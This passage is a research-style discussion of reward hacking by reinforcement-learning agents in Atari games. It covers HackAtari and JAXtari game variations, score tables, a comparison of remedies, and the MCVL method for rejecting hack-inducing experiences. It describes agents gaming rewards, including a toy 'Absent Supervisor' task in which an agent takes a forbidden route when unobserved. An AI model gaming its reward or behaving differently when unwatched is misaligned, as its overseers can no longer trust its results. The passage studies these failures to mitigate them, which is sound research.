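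HackAtari began with 50 variations of 16 games and had more than 224 variations a year later. Several of those for Bank Heist could help explain why an agent keeps changing cities:

- One picks the next city at random. An agent that had memorised a route from one gate to the next bank should do worse, while an agent that looks for the nearest bank should cope better.
- One lets the player return to the previous city. If banks still move after each crossing, the agent could go back and forth between two familiar mazes.
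- One gives the player unlimited fuel. If the agent then crosses much less often, it was probably crossing for fuel.
- One removes the police. If crossings fall, the agent was probably escaping.

None of these variations keeps the banks in place when the player leaves, which would be a more direct test. *HackAtari* describes the changes to the cities but doesn't report how any agent plays after those changes.

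In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used HackAtari to test agents on game variations meant to be easier than the originals. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the standard games, except for some with simplified input, which had trained on fewer. The researchers also recruited people online, let them practise a standard game for 10 to 15 minutes, and tested them on that game and one variation of it. The final data covered 128 people and 15 games.

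In the Bank Heist variation, police cars replace two banks, and each bank robbed is worth 50 points. These are the average scores, leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of each agent's or person's episodes:

| Player | Standard game | Two banks become police cars |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,062 | 0 |
| DQN | 1,064 | 0 |
| MDQN | 1,319 | 0 |
| i-DQN | 1,291 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 388 | 0 |
| People | 269 | 242 |
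| Random play | 13 | 0 |

All five agents in the table are model-free, and the study tested no model-based agents, so it can't show whether DreamerV3 or STORM would fail in the same way.

Blüml and colleagues measure the change relative to random play. If S and R are the scores of the agent and of random play in the standard game, and S′ and R′ are their scores in the variation, then for an agent that beats random play:

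performance change = (S′ − R′) ÷ (S − R) − 1

For PPO this is 0 ÷ 1,049 − 1, or −100%. For people it is 242 ÷ 256 − 1, or about −5%.

This variation is probably not easier. People scored slightly worse, and the score for random play dropped to 0. The police chase the player from the start, whereas in the standard game they appear only after a robbery. Still, agents that could rob dozens of banks in the standard game typically failed to rob even one in the variation, so their skill must have depended on details of the standard game. The scores can't show whether those details involved the gates, the positions of the banks or the absence of police at the start.

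Other variations were clearly easier. When the cars in Freeway stood still, the average human score rose from 17.7 crossings to 35.8, while DQN's fell from 27 to 0. Not every agent failed, as IMPALA's score rose from 33 to 35. DQN had not been hacking its reward in the standard game, because crossing the road is what Freeway rewards. A collapse in a changed game is therefore evidence of a brittle policy, but only sometimes of a shortcut that defeats the game's purpose.

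Training a new agent on the variation also helps. In Pong with an opponent that stands still after returning the ball, a PPO agent trained on the standard game scored −12.6, but PPO agents trained on the variation reached 18.1. The changed game was therefore easy enough to learn, and the first agent's low score was due to its policy.

The same check helps explain why agents in Kangaroo punch monkeys instead of climbing. *HackAtari* reports that PPO scored 0 in a version without monkeys or coconuts, even after training on it for 10 million frames. People who had practised the standard game averaged 12,200 points in the modified version. PPO didn't learn to climb even with no monkeys to punch, so the points for punching can't be the only obstacle. This supports Toromanoff and colleagues' view that the agents explore too little.

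Changing what the agent sees can also help reveal shortcuts. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, masked everything on the screen except the objects. In Pong with the static opponent, a PPO agent that saw ordinary images fell from 21 points to −4.4, while one that saw only the objects scored 20. Masking did not reliably protect agents when the rules of other games changed.

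Blüml and colleagues report that PPO agents given four kinds of masked images scored between 781 and 1,192 in the standard game of Bank Heist. If the masks hide the city blocks, as they hide the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, an agent can score over 1,000 without seeing the streets. A high score with hidden blocks would be weak evidence that an agent remembers the street layout, whether or not it stays near the gates.

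### Rewriting the game

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) is a from-scratch rewrite of 45 Atari games that can run thousands of copies at once on a graphics processor. Researchers can change the rules directly in the code, including rules they can't change by editing the console's memory. A PPO agent can train on 100 million steps in under an hour, so it is practical to train new agents on many variations.

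Researchers can also use a rewritten game to test whether an exploit depends on a bug in the original code or the emulator. If it does, the exploit should disappear in the new version unless the programmers copied the bug. *JAXtari* notes that policies don't transfer directly between the two versions, so researchers would have to train an agent in each and compare the behaviours.

The rewriting can introduce new loopholes. To catch these, the team used language models to compare the code with the games' manuals, and people then played both versions side by side. In Frostbite, reversing the ice normally removes a block from the player's igloo. The check flagged a rule that lets the player reverse the ice without losing a block once the igloo is complete, but the original game has the same rule.

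According to *JAXtari*, agents find the same shortcuts in the new versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist as in the originals. The paper doesn't describe the Bank Heist shortcut. Its experiments used only PPO, which is model-free, so they provide no evidence about world-model agents.

### Comparing remedies

A remedy for game exploits may do nothing about model exploitation, and the reverse is also true:

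| Remedy | Effect on game exploits | Effect on model exploitation | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the behaviour | Can make a known exploit unprofitable | None, unless the false reward involves the same behaviour | May push the agent towards another shortcut |
| Ending training episodes at a lost life | Removes any gain after a death | Makes the end of play easier to predict | Agent avoids worthwhile risks |
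| Cap on episode length | Limits the total score from a loop | None | Cuts off good play too |
| More frequent real data | Confirms the exploit | Corrects false rewards that the agent pursues | Uses more real play or allows less training per step |
| Shorter imagined rollouts | May hide delayed rewards | Gives errors less time to build up | Agent relies more on the critic |
| Penalty for model uncertainty | None once the model is sure of the exploit | Steers the agent away from doubtful predictions | Less exploration |

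JAXtari includes an optional change to Bank Heist that sets the reward for killing a police car with dynamite to −500. I found no published test of this penalty, and the experiments in the JAXtari paper use 15 other games.

The penalty's strength depends on how researchers process the reward. On the raw score, the 500-point penalty outweighs the 450 points for robbing nine banks in a city. But the training setup in *JAXtari* clips rewards to −1, 0 or 1, which would turn the penalty into −1. An agent could then make up for a destroyed police car by robbing a single bank.

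The penalty could also make the gates more attractive, because a player who can't destroy police cars has to escape them, and leaving the city is a good way to do so. Researchers who use the penalty should therefore count gate crossings as well as explosions.

Ending training episodes when the agent loses a life does not directly affect shortcuts that don't involve losing one. Saunders and colleagues trained a blocker to veto fatal actions, but it did not reliably stop the Road Runner exploit.

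Capping episode length limits the reported score more than it changes the agent's behaviour. In Seaquest, a PPO agent in JAXtari passed 150,000 points before it reached the limit of 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes. DreamerV3's discount horizon is 22 seconds, so a 30-minute limit gives it almost no reason to leave a loop that keeps scoring points.

Score caps can also hide differences between players. HackAtari's tests stopped at 50,000 points, and people playing Donkey Kong without barrels averaged 50,000 with a standard deviation of 0. They all reached the limit, so their scores don't show who played better.

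An agent that collects real data more often trains less on each stored step. If DreamerV3 replayed 64 stored steps for every new one instead of 128, it would collect new data twice as often relative to training. Atari 100k fixes the amount of real play, so this change would also halve the total amount of training.

The source of the new data may matter more than the amount. Collecting data where the model makes large errors worked well for Chen and colleagues' agent, and it could also reveal good behaviour that the model underrates.

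The evidence that shorter imagined rollouts help is modest, since SimPLe did about equally well with 25 and 50 steps. Shorter rollouts also don't protect against a false reward one step away. If DreamerV3 used 5 steps instead of 15, each rollout would cover a third of a second. The actor would then learn about anything later only through the critic, which could have learned the same mistake from imagined rewards.

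A penalty for model uncertainty requires some estimate of when the model is guessing. One option is to train several world models and subtract their disagreement from the predicted reward:

adjusted reward = average prediction − β × standard deviation of the predictions

β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five models predict rewards of 0, 0, 0, 10 and 50 for driving through a gate, while all five predict 10 for a familiar bank. The average for the gate is 12, so an agent without the penalty chooses the gate. The standard deviation is about 19, and subtracting it with β = 1 lowers the gate's value to about −7, so the agent chooses the bank.

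If the gate really is worth 12, the penalty makes the agent avoid the better option, and the agent may never collect the data that would show this. The penalty also fails when all the models make the same mistake, which is likely if none of them can represent a small object. DreamerV3 and STORM don't use such a penalty, so their results don't show how well it would work. The randomness that Ha and Schmidhuber added to their Doom model had a similar purpose, but it affected all predictions instead of only the doubtful ones.

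### Screening each new experience

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tried to stop an agent from learning a hack in the first place. Their method, MCVL, treats each new experience as a possible change to what the agent wants, and uses the agent's current values to judge that change. It works in four steps:

1. The agent compares the reward it received with the reward it expected. If they are close, it stores the experience without further checks.
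2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself. One trains for a fixed number of steps on the existing data, and the other trains equally long on the same data plus the new experience.
3. Both copies play a number of rollouts. The agent scores them with its current reward predictor and value estimates, which it keeps fixed during the comparison.
4. If the copy that used the new experience scores at least as well, the agent stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

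In Box Moving, a small grid game, the MCVL agent is supposed to move a box up. A faulty cell at the bottom gives 5 points, but collecting them repeatedly moves the box down. A copy of the agent that learns about the cell neglects the box, so it scores worse by the agent's current values and the agent rejects the experience. In another version, the agent can collect the points without neglecting the box, and it accepts the experience.

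The agent needs some initial data without hacks, or it can't tell the intended task from the exploit. For the grid games, the researchers collected this data in versions with the loophole removed. For the simulated robots, random actions were enough because they were unlikely to trigger the exploit.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid games and three robot tasks, with ten seeds each:

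| Task | Unintended source of reward |
|---|---|
| Box Moving | A cell that gives 5 points while the box moves the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden route that costs nothing when the supervisor is away, which is half the time |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket that makes all the tomatoes look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch that changes the reward for a rock from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | 50 points for keeping a robot arm in a small region for 15 frames |
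| Ant | A bonus from a simulated sensor fault at high speed and contact force |
| HalfCheetah | A bonus from a simulated sensor fault when the robot runs fast with its front low |

The ordinary agents learned the hacks, but in all seven tasks the agents with MCVL reached a final performance comparable to that of agents trained on the intended reward. In Tomato Watering, this worked only because the researchers gave MCVL a model that tracked the true state of the tomatoes regardless of the bucket.

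The researchers also proved that if the agent's estimates are never more than 3 points from the true intended return, MCVL always rejects an experience that would lower that return by more than 6 points and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 6. The threshold is twice the maximum error because the estimates for the two copies can be wrong in opposite directions. The estimates are not guaranteed to be this accurate in a new game.

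Opryshko and colleagues did not test MCVL on Atari games or on agents that train inside a world model. MCVL might catch the blinking platforms in Q\*bert, because the sudden points would differ from the expected reward. It would probably accept crossings in Bank Heist, because a bank near the gate earns ordinary points, which may not trigger a check. Even if a check ran, a policy that robs more banks would score better by the agent's current values.

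If a world-model agent discards every experience of an exploit, its model never learns what happens there and may predict even more reward than the exploit gives. One solution would be to train the model on those experiences but not start the actor's practice rollouts from them. The actor could still reach the exploit from other starting points, so researchers would have to test whether this solution works.

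### Why a better model can make game exploits worse

If a world model predicts every return correctly, it ranks all policies as the real game does, so the agent cannot exploit errors in the model. But the agent still maximises the same reward, so if an exploit earns the most reward in the real game, an accurate model will help the agent find and practise it.

Suppose an agent can play as intended for 60 points, use a game exploit for 100, or pursue a false shortcut that really earns 10. Its predictions might change like this as the model improves:

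| World model | Intended play | Game exploit | False shortcut | Agent's choice | Real points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 55 | 40 | 80 | False shortcut | 10 |
| Better | 60 | 45 | 12 | Intended play | 60 |
| Accurate | 60 | 100 | 10 | Game exploit | 100 |

The agent plays as intended only while its model is accurate enough to rule out the false shortcut but too crude to predict the exploit. A researcher who observed the agent at this stage might conclude that the reward was fine. Improving the model further would then raise the score and make the behaviour worse.

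In games where intended play earns the most reward, a better model makes the agent play better. Where an exploit earns more, the remedy is to change the reward, the rules or the wrapper.
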